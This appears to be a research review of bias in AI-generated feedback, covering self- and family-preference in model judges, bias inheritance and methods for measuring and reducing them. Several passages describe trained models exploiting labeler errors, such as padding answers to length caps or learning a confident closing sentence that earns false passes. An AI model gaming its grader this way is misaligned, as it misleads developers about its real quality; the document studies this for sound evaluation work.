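# Reducing bias in AI-generated feedback with human reference labels, labelers from other model families and human audits

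## How AI feedback is used and how its biases spread

A large language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, called post-training, it learns from feedback on its own answers, such as which of two replies is better, whether a solution is correct, or how many checklist items a reply satisfies. People once supplied almost all of this feedback, but other language models now supply much of it because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Language models also grade many of the benchmarks that developers use to compare finished systems.

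An AI labeler is a model that scores or compares outputs, for training or for evaluation. Papers on evaluation call it a judge, and papers on training often call it a verifier. The candidate is the output being assessed, or the model that wrote it. AI labels can be very cheap. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, put the cost of grading 1,000 medical tasks at $133.20 with the large model Claude Opus 4.6 and at 8 cents with the small open model GPT oss 20B. But a labeler's mistakes tend to follow patterns. Some labelers favour long answers or text from related models, and a model trained on their labels can learn the same preferences.

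### Where AI labels enter

The classic route starts from preference pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, then learns to score the marked answers higher. The standard assumption is that the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

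P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Finally, the model being trained writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*.

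Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same process, but an AI labeler picks the better answer in each pair. An early example was Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model revised its own answers using written principles and an AI evaluator then chose between pairs of answers.

Many current pipelines use the labeler's verdict directly as the training reward. In Plesner and colleagues' version, the labeler checks each answer against a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for sending the patient to a doctor and 3 for naming the likely cause, and subtract 4 for a wrong dose. A reply that sends the patient to a doctor but doesn't name the likely cause and gives a wrong dose earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the labeler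 misses the dosing error, the reply earns 0.625.

Developers also use AI labels to choose which synthetic text goes into a training set. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes rejection sampling, in which developers sample several answers to a prompt, rank them, and fine-tune the model on only the best one or few. When a preference model does the ranking, no one has to read the discarded answers.

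The last use of AI feedback is benchmark scoring, where a labeler compares two models' answers or grades them against a rubric, and the win rates or average scores make up a leaderboard. These uses overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) points out that a label may end up as a reward term, a monitoring signal or a filtering decision, so a few errors on important criteria matter more than a good overall score suggests.

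### Self-preference, family preference and bias inheritance

Self-preference is a labeler's excess support for its own outputs, beyond what their quality warrants. The second half of that definition causes most of the trouble. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models pick sets of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 and then score all the sets from 1 to 7, with the source hidden. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and other models' sets 3.79, which looks like plain favouritism. Yet nearly every other labeler also put Kimi's sets near the top. The researchers then allowed for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each labeler, and left out two labelers that gave almost everything the same marks. What remained of self-preference was 0.003 points. (The sets contained no prose by the models, so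 the result leaves open how a labeler treats text in its own style.)

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, architecture or ancestry, such as Qwen or Llama. Family preference is a labeler's excess support for outputs of other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), labelers from four families compared answers from all four. The Gemma labeler gave Gemma answers 54.3% of the available support, while the other three labelers gave them 45.9% on average, a lift of 8.4 percentage points. Llama had the smallest lift, 3.4 points, and the overall lift was 6.7 points. By comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in a snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard's top ten was 1.09 points. The four families tested date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

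Bias inheritance occurs when a model trained on a labeler's labels picks up the labeler's systematic errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* for a narrower case, in which a model trains on text it wrote. They fine-tuned a Llama model on a mix of real biographies and biographies it had written, then asked it to name people's professions. Its accuracy rose for men and fell for women.

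In that case the bias spread through text, but it can also spread through scores alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers and a labeler scored them. Some labelers were told in a system prompt that they loved elephants or another animal, but the small model never saw the animal's name. After 80 training steps, the small model's preferences had moved toward the labeler's animal in 17 of the 46 valid set-ups, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The shifts were small, changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and they seldom changed the model's actual answers.

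### One biased label, from labeler to leaderboard

A modest bias can grow as it passes through the pipeline. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time, while an AI labeler chooses it 70% of the time. A reward model that fits the AI's labels under the formula above must give the longer answer an extra reward of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

Liu, Shi and Sun state that ideal training on the penalised objective makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model wrote long and short answers equally often, the odds of a long one become (7/3) to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1, the model writes long answers 70% of the time, matching the labeler's preference. With τ = 0.5 it writes them 84% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 almost always.

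If the same labeler then compares the trained model with the starting model, the trained model wins 57% of comparisons at τ = 0.5 and 60% at τ = 0.1, even though their answers are equally good. The leaderboard therefore shows progress where people would see none. A model related to the labeler and with the same bias would give the same result. This is one way preference leakage can arise, where a model gets inflated scores from a labeler that produced its training data or is related to the model that did.

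Checking the reward model before training may not reveal the problem. Liu, Shi and Sun note that training moves the language model toward answers that were rare or absent in the original preference data, and that a reward model that is accurate on the old answers may not be accurate on the new ones.

Something close to this happens in real training runs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model five times, on the same prompts and rubrics, and changed only the labeler. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the untrained model scored 0.257. The gap between the best and worst trained models was therefore about as large as the smallest gain from training. With gpt-oss-120b as the labeler, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character cap, compared with about 4% of the untrained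 model's. The extra length seems to have done little to improve scores. When the researchers added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini as the labeler, the average answer shrank by more than half and the score, measured under the cap, rose from 0.296 to 0.314. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers of every run, so one of the five trained models was graded by its own labeler.

### Random and systematic error

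*Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a labeling error as random if, among answers of the same true quality, it does not depend on the prompt or the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

If a labeler passes 90% of truly good outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of truly bad ones (its specificity), good outputs receive an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect labeler. If the errors are random, they only weaken the training signal to 70% of its full strength, and it still favors good outputs. The model cannot learn to cause these errors because nothing about an answer predicts them.

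If the wrongly passed outputs all share a confident closing sentence, the overall error rates stay the same, but the model can learn to write that sentence every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested errors tied to a property of the output and found that they slowed training, stalled it or made it collapse, depending on the type of error.

Average agreement is therefore a limited guide to how well a labeler will work in training. Plesner and colleagues measured how well cheap labelers matched stronger reference models, using the F1 score, which combines missed passes and false passes into one number. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the grader produced some of the best results on the hard medical tasks, but when Qwen3 8B graded a model identical to itself, that model ended up worse than before training. The researchers did not establish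 why. One plausible explanation is that the two labelers made different kinds of errors, which F1 would not show because it does not distinguish scattered mistakes from concentrated ones.

There is fair evidence that much AI labeling error is systematic. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), AI annotators agreed more with each other than with human annotators on all but the easiest fifth of the items. Across models and prompts, a higher F1 score was not associated with a smaller bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favor length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery more than people do.

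In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer y:

A(x, y) = H(x, y) + b(x, y) + e

Here A is the AI reward, H the reward people would give, b the bias and e random noise. Averaging over more labels drives e toward zero but does not change b. Bias can distort a ranking only when b differs between answers, because a constant b cancels when two answers are compared.

Suppose two models are equally good, so people would prefer each half the time, but a labeler adds 6.7 percentage points to one model's win rate, the average family lift in Awuni and colleagues' data. With n independent labels, the random error of a win rate near 50% is about 50/√n percentage points. The typical total error is √(random error² + bias²).

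| Labels | Random error (points) | Bias (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 AI | 1.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 AI | 0.05 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The million AI labels are about four times further from the truth than the thousand human ones, but they look far more certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 56.6% to 56.8% when the true value is 50%. At this bias, 56 human labels do as well as any number of AI labels. If the bias were 1 point instead, the million AI labels would be more accurate than the thousand human ones, and it would take 2,500 human labels to match them.

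Pooling human and AI labels barely reduces the bias. Adding a thousand human labels to a million AI labels lowers it only from 6.7 points to 6.69. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) makes the same point about training data: adding a few human comparisons to many AI ones does not in general correct the bias. It is more useful to measure the bias, b, with the human labels and then subtract it.

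### Which errors the remedies reach

For random error, more AI labels are usually enough. Systematic error needs something from outside the labeler.

A human reference set, also called gold data, is a set of items that people label under a fixed protocol to serve as the standard. If the AI labeler has judged the same items, the human labels can be used as calibration labels in corrections such as prediction-powered inference, which adjusts an average of many AI labels by the error measured on a few human ones. These methods correct for any consistent gap between the AI labeler and those people on the kinds of items they labeled, even one nobody suspected, but not for errors the people make themselves. For example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that human annotators tend to prefer answers that match a user's views, which teaches models to flatter.

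Using a labeler from a different model family removes the favouritism that labelers show towards related models. It may also stop the trained model from inheriting some of the labeler's preferences. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the animal preference when the labeler came from a different family. Biases common to many families remain. In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model's answers still grew longer under labelers from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A panel, which combines the verdicts of several labelers, has the same limit, because labelers that make the same mistakes add little to the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent labelers that would provide as much information.

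An audit is a human review of a sample of AI labels, chosen by a stated rule. It can show how often the labeler errs, on which kinds of item, and whether that changes over time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends breaking the errors down by category, since an acceptable average can hide a category in which the labeler is mostly wrong. A random sample of 300 labels has a 74% chance of missing a mistake that occurs in one label out of 1,000. Fixing the errors an audit finds requires changing the labeler or correcting its labels.

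## Measuring whether a labeler favours its own model or family

As with Kimi K2.6's story elements, a labeler may often vote for its own answers because they really are better, so counting those votes isn't enough to show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%.

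Opus and Qwen both ranked their own answers somewhat higher than the other labelers did, Opus by 0.97 positions and Qwen by 0.32. Opus ranked its own answers at 1.0 on average and the others ranked them at about 2.0, while Qwen ranked its own at about 6.7 and the others ranked them at about 7.0. The self-vote rate makes Opus look extremely biased and Qwen look unbiased because it doesn't account for how highly the other labelers ranked the same answers. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself the most, with a self-vote rate of 89.5%. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, and the other labelers ranked them at about 4.7.

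All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. This comparison uses the other models' rankings as the standard of quality, and no doctors had yet rated the answers. Every test of self-preference needs a standard from outside the labeler, and most of the ways a test can fail come from the standard it uses.

### Comparing labelers on the same candidate

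Awuni and colleagues, who found the family lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, used a fully crossed design. Labelers from all four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged every pairing of the families' answers. There were 194 prompts, 6 pairings, 2 presentation orders and 4 labelers, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No labeler judged text it had written, so the experiment measures family preference, not self-preference. An answer scores 1 if it wins in both orders, and each answer scores 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order.

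Let P(j, c) be the average support that labeler j gives to candidate family c. Each comparison hands out one unit of support between two answers, so every labeler's support averages 0.5 over the four families. It can be split up as follows:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is the general strength of candidate c, and g(j, c) is the extra support that labeler j gives it. Both are deviations from an average, so the b terms sum to zero over the candidates, and the g terms sum to zero over the candidates for each labeler and over the labelers for each candidate. The family preference of a family f is g(f, f).

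The natural test stays with one labeler and compares candidates. For example, it asks whether the Qwen labeler supports Qwen answers more than it supports the rest. Since the labeler's deviations sum to zero, the other three candidates average −(b(f) + g(f, f))/3, and the gap is

(b(f) + g(f, f)) + (b(f) + g(f, f))/3 = 4/3 × (b(f) + g(f, f))

The candidate's strength, b(f), is still in the result. The better test stays with one candidate and compares labelers. The other three labelers give family f an average of b(f) − g(f, f)/3 above 0.5, so the gap is

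(b(f) + g(f, f)) − (b(f) − g(f, f)/3) = 4/3 × g(f, f)

Strength now cancels, because all four labelers are judging the same answers. The two tests give very different pictures of the same data:

| Family | Support from its own labeler | Same labeler's support for other families | Other labelers' support for this family | Gap between candidates | Gap between labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
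| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Llama's last figure is off by 0.001 because of rounding. Qwen wrote the strongest answers, which accounts for 0.084 of its apparent bias of 0.160 and leaves a preference of 0.076. Yi wrote the weakest answers, which lowers its score by 0.080 and hides a preference of the same size. Across the four families, the gap between candidates correlates at 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers, so it mostly measures quality.

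The overall lift of 6.7 points is the average of the last column, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The lift is smaller, about 5 points, when measured against the average of all four labelers, because each of the other labelers also favours its own family, which disadvantages the other families.

This method needs a balanced design, in which every labeler judges the same pairs equally often. It also assumes the other labelers are a fair standard. If labelers from three other families all rated Gemma's style lower than people do, a fair Gemma labeler would look biased toward its own family.

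Awuni and colleagues therefore had two people label 400 pairs without knowing the source. The two agreed on 266 pairs. The researchers had dropped a third annotator under quality rules fixed in advance. They then predicted the AI labelers' support from whether labeler and candidate were related, with and without the human verdict as a second predictor. If related labelers were only recognising quality that people also see, the family effect should shrink once the human verdict is included. Instead, it rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds, so a related candidate's odds of support were roughly 45% higher either way. The human labels were noisy, though, so controlling for them removes only part of any difference in quality.

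The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was positive in all 72 alternative analyses, with estimates from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen labeler. One reason for the spread is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of whether it comes first or second. The labelers reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so on 78.8%.

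Random wavering can't produce a reversal rate as high as Gemma's, because a labeler that picks its favourite with probability p each time reverses on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than half. A labeler that picks the first answer with probability q, whatever the answers are, reverses on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, and Gemma's rate implies a q of about 0.88. Counting reversed pairs as 0.5 removes the position bias but also dilutes any family preference. On pairs with a stable verdict, the lift was 21.1 points, though labelers that reversed less often supplied a disproportionate share of these.

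### Whether familiar text explains it

Even when a labeler isn't told who wrote an answer, some answers can be more predictable to it than others. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities as exp(−average log-probability per token), so predictable text has low perplexity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

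Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this familiarity is the real cause of self-preference. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on and grouped them by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six models tested favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, four of the six chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. These were small models from 2023, and the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference.

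Awuni and colleagues found the same link within model families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the labeler's own family and −1.38 for the others, so the labeler gave tokens from its own family about twice the probability. When they added this log-probability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, but remained significant.

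The 61% isn't the share of family preference caused by familiarity, because good answers may also be more predictable, and shared training data could make text from a model in the same family both more familiar and more appealing to the labeler. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

Evidence from another setting also suggests that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers labelers that check answers against a list of criteria, sorted outputs into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable group, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on medical ones, where 1 means no self-preference. However, self-preference nearly disappeared in the story-element test by Chae and colleagues, where no prose could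 sound familiar.

### Comparing a labeler's wrong answers with another model's

Mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions provide a firmer standard, because an answer is either right or wrong. Several earlier studies took questions that the labeler had got wrong and a rival had got right, and counted how often the labeler still chose its own answer, which looks like clear favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. It will then often vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Their control works like this:

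1. Take a question that the labeler got wrong and a reference model got right.
2. Show the labeler both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the labeler's answer with a wrong answer to the same question from a third model, and repeat. If several models got it wrong, average over them.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and test whether the average difference over all questions is above zero.

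On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 35.2% of the time. It did poorly on the exam but had no detectable self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time, a difference of 19.3 percentage points.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. In the abstract, they write that 51% of examples stay significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias survived. But in the body, they report that the labeler's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and only 10.4% exceeds the control. The detailed results fit the account in the body. Self-votes fell sharply in all 54 combinations of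 model and dataset. The excess remained significant in 28 combinations (52%) and was zero or negative in 21 (39%, though they report 44% in the body).

The 89.6% is the average drop from the raw rate of self-votes, which is 50% even for a labeler that chooses at random. It does not mean that nine in ten labelers are fair. Qwen2.5 72B's figure on MMLU fell by 69%, but a large preference remained. About half of the earlier findings still hold, though the effects are much smaller. These include all six results in translation and truthfulness but only two of eleven in mathematics.

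The control assumes that the labeler finds the third model's wrong answer about as plausible as its own. This may not hold, because a labeler that once worked out "C" may do so again while judging, and so prefer its own answer without favouring its own text. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only third-model answers with the same final choice as the labeler's. Qwen2.5 72B's average excess across three datasets fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Repeating the same mistake therefore doesn't explain all of the excess, but the estimates for single models are rough.

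### Measuring against gold judgments or human ratings

Open-ended answers are seldom simply wrong, so their quality has to come from somebody's ratings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take the share of comparisons a labeler awards to its own answers and subtract the share that a gold standard awards to the same answers. For their gold standard they used the majority vote of three AI models from outside the families under test. In symbols, the score is the average over prompts of

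σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here δ is the true quality gap between the two answers and b is the labeler's bias. When Qwen2.5 72B's answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen's win rate was 52.3% with Qwen as the judge, 50.0% with Llama as the judge and 54.5% under the gold standard. Qwen therefore, if anything, underrated its own answers, although comparing only the two judges would suggest mild self-preference.

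The score depends on the opponent as well as the bias. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 points to the win rate when the two answers are equally good, but only 2 points when the quality gap is 3. Scores for two labelers are therefore comparable only if the quality gap to the opponent was about the same for both.

Errors in the gold standard also matter. On 100 pairs, human annotators gave the stronger model 63% of the wins and the gold standard gave it 66%, and the two agreed on 74 of the pairs. This 3-point difference is small for a win rate, but it is larger than the self-preference scores of many of the bigger models, such as 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 14B.

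A more serious problem is that an incompetent labeler can appear to favour itself. A labeler that guesses gives itself about half the wins, so if its answers deserve only 8%, it scores 42 points without favouring anyone. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models show less self-preference, partly because the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model scored 41.7 points. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same released data and found the reverse. On the comparisons that each labeler should have lost, the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models showed no excess preference for their own answers, while the 14B and 32B models showed excesses of 9.2 and 11.9 points. The larger models had low overall scores partly because they also failed to recognise some of their own good answers, which offset this excess in the average.

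Chen and colleagues also had another model rewrite both answers in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, as expected if labelers respond to familiar wording. But rewriting may also have narrowed the quality gap between the answers, which alone would lower the score of a labeler that often guesses.

Human ratings avoid the circularity of using AI models as the standard. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected ratings from three trained annotators for each of 5,364 answers, written by nine models for 596 prompts. They then fitted a regression in which the labeler's rating is the sum of these parts:

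- a constant for the labeler, which absorbs general leniency or severity
- the human rating multiplied by a slope, which shows how closely the labeler follows people
- a self-preference term, counted only if the labeler wrote the answer
- a family term, counted only if a relative wrote it
- a constant for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness or conciseness, plus random error

In one of their illustrations, the slope is 0.8 and the self-preference term is 0.25. The labeler then gives an answer that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer itself and 0.40 otherwise.

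GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly, and labelers from the GPT and Claude families also favoured other models in their own family. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters because nearly all average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1, and the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02.

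The regression assumes that human ratings measure quality well, but there is reason to doubt that here. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement), partly because most answers got high marks. Noise in the ratings flattens the slope, so the self-preference term includes some of the real difference in quality. For example, if half of the variation in human ratings is noise and a fair labeler writes answers that are truly 0.1 better than average, the regression will estimate its self-preference at 0.05. The same error makes a weak model look self-critical, so it could have contributed to the results for both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Replacing the human ratings with those of unrelated AI models gave a similar pattern, which is reassuring. A separate constant for each candidate model would remove the problem, because the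 regression would then compare labelers on the same candidate, as the crossed design does.

### Using pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair labeler should choose each about half the time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used this idea to build a test that needs no human labels. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

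Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and a vote for its own answer counted only if the model chose that answer both times. As a baseline, each model also judged pairs of equally good answers from two other models, with one answer marked in advance as the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9, meaning it favoured other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

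A labeler may look neutral only because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each model 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points and required it to get 80% right. Seven of the twenty models failed. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, showed almost no self-preference (−0.1 points), but only because its verdict almost always changed with the order of the answers.

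Yang and colleagues' baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although they say it does. If either answer in a baseline pair is equally likely to be the target, the baseline is half the share of pairs with a stable verdict, whatever the labeler's taste. For example, a labeler might always prefer bullet points and always use them, while half of its competitors use them. It would choose its own answer 75% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, even though it treats everyone's bullet points alike. The test measures whether a labeler's taste benefits its own answers, which is often what an evaluator needs to know, but it doesn't isolate a preference for the labeler's own text.

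The results also depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini rate as equal in quality. Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 answers, mostly close calls, and had three experts sort them into groups of equal quality. The automatic method matched the experts on 79.8% of pairs.

They then tried to reduce the bias in four models that strongly favoured themselves. Each labeler chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of naming an overall winner, and the answer chosen on most criteria won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the models still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three improved by at most about 19% on average, so the method is a partial remedy at best.

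Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased against itself, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked its own answers 0.65 positions too high on the doctors' questions. The tasks and methods differed as well as the models, so a result for one labeler version or task may not hold for another, and each new version or task needs a new test.

### Choosing a test and collecting enough data

The choice depends mainly on what can serve as the standard of quality.

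| Available standard | Suitable test | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with checkable answers | The labeler's wrong answers against a third model's | Bias on questions the labeler gets right |
| Labelers from several families | Crossed comparison on the same candidates | Biases the other labelers share |
| Human ratings of the same answers | Regression with a constant for each candidate | Tastes that people and the labeler don't share |
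| Strong AI models from outside the tested families | Equal-quality pairs, or a gold win rate | The outside models' own biases |

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Check competence first, with about 100 pairs in which one answer is clearly better. If the labeler is near chance, its self-preference score means little.
2. Show every pair in both orders, and report how often the verdict changes.
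3. Run the highest test in the table that the task allows. For open-ended work that is usually the crossed comparison, since it needs no human labels and candidate quality cancels out.
4. To separate self-preference from family preference, include at least two models per family. Then compare three verdicts on the same answer: its author's, a relative's and an outsider's.
5. Have people label a random subset without seeing the source. Otherwise a labeler that disagrees with the rest because it is right will look biased.

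The amount of data needed depends on the smallest bias that matters. For a 90% chance of detecting an average difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent prompts is about

n = 10.5 × s²/d²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two verdicts on a prompt. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed 119 prompts to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. In win rates that is a large bias. If two labelers disagree on 30% of pairs, s² is about 0.3, and the formula gives these numbers:

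| Smallest lift to detect (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 15 | 140 |
| 10 | 315 |
| 6.7 | 700 |
| 2 | 7,900 |

Making several comparisons per prompt reduces these numbers, but less than proportionally, because verdicts on the same prompt are correlated. Awuni and colleagues compared each family with three opponents on 194 prompts and got 95% intervals of about ±2.7 points per family. At that precision, a study has a 90% chance of detecting a lift of about 4.5 points. For most purposes, 200 prompts in a fully crossed design are a sensible minimum.

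The wrong-answer test can need far more questions because it uses only those the labeler gets wrong. Roytburg and colleagues got only 20 usable cases for Qwen2.5 72B from a 500-problem mathematics benchmark. At that rate, getting 119 cases would take about 3,000 problems, and more for a stronger model.

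## Changing what the labeler sees and how it is asked

The cheapest measures change only the prompt or the answers the labeler reads, and require no human labels or new labeler. Developers can hide each answer's source, show the answers in both orders, reword them, or ask about separate criteria instead of an overall winner. These measures work well against the effects of names, order and formatting, but they only partly reduce self-preference, apparently because much of it comes from the answers' content.

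### Hiding who wrote each answer

Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference when labelers scored unsigned sets of story elements. They then added labels saying who had selected each set. Each of the ten labelers received 40 pairs of sets, one of its own and one from another model, which it had earlier rated about equally. It scored every set twice, once described as its own selection and once as another language model's, regardless of which model had selected it. Labelers scored the same set 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when it was described as their own.

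All ten labelers showed this gap. Six of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored sets labelled as their own higher than unlabelled sets, and sets labelled as other models' work lower. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for its supposed own work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others'. In a second test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

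Showing real model names had a different effect in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. On 200 of the doctors' questions, labelers ranked their own answers 1.24 positions too high with names hidden and 1.15 positions too high with names shown. One possible reason is that a model doesn't always correctly identify its own product name, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous.

Blinding should therefore remove phrases such as "your previous answer" as well as names. This matters most when a model reviews its own draft, because the conversation shows that the model wrote it. Starting a new conversation that doesn't mention the source avoids this and has no drawback.

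### Showing the answers in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask twice with the order of the answers swapped, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise record a tie. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% for 21 labelers, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that have it. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen3 8B's repeated verdicts were almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.992.

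The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that test, which used chatbot answers. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs where the model's verdict changed with the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times.

If only the overall win rate matters, putting the answers in random order is enough, because position bias cancels on average. This requires no extra calls. If individual labels matter, as they do for training pairs, the labeler needs to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

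Swapping can lower a labeler's measured accuracy when ties count as errors. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested it on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal, so every tie is an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%. When a verdict flips with the order, a single call is right half the time on average, so giving ties half credit would cancel the loss. Swapping shows which verdicts can't be trusted, and developers can send those pairs to a person or leave them out of training.

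Swapping the order of the answers does not reduce self-preference. Suppose the log-odds that a labeler picks its own answer are q + s + p when that answer comes first and q + s − p when it comes second, where q is the difference in quality, s is the self-preference and p is the position bias. Averaging the two gives q + s, which removes the position bias but still includes the self-preference.

### Rewording the answers

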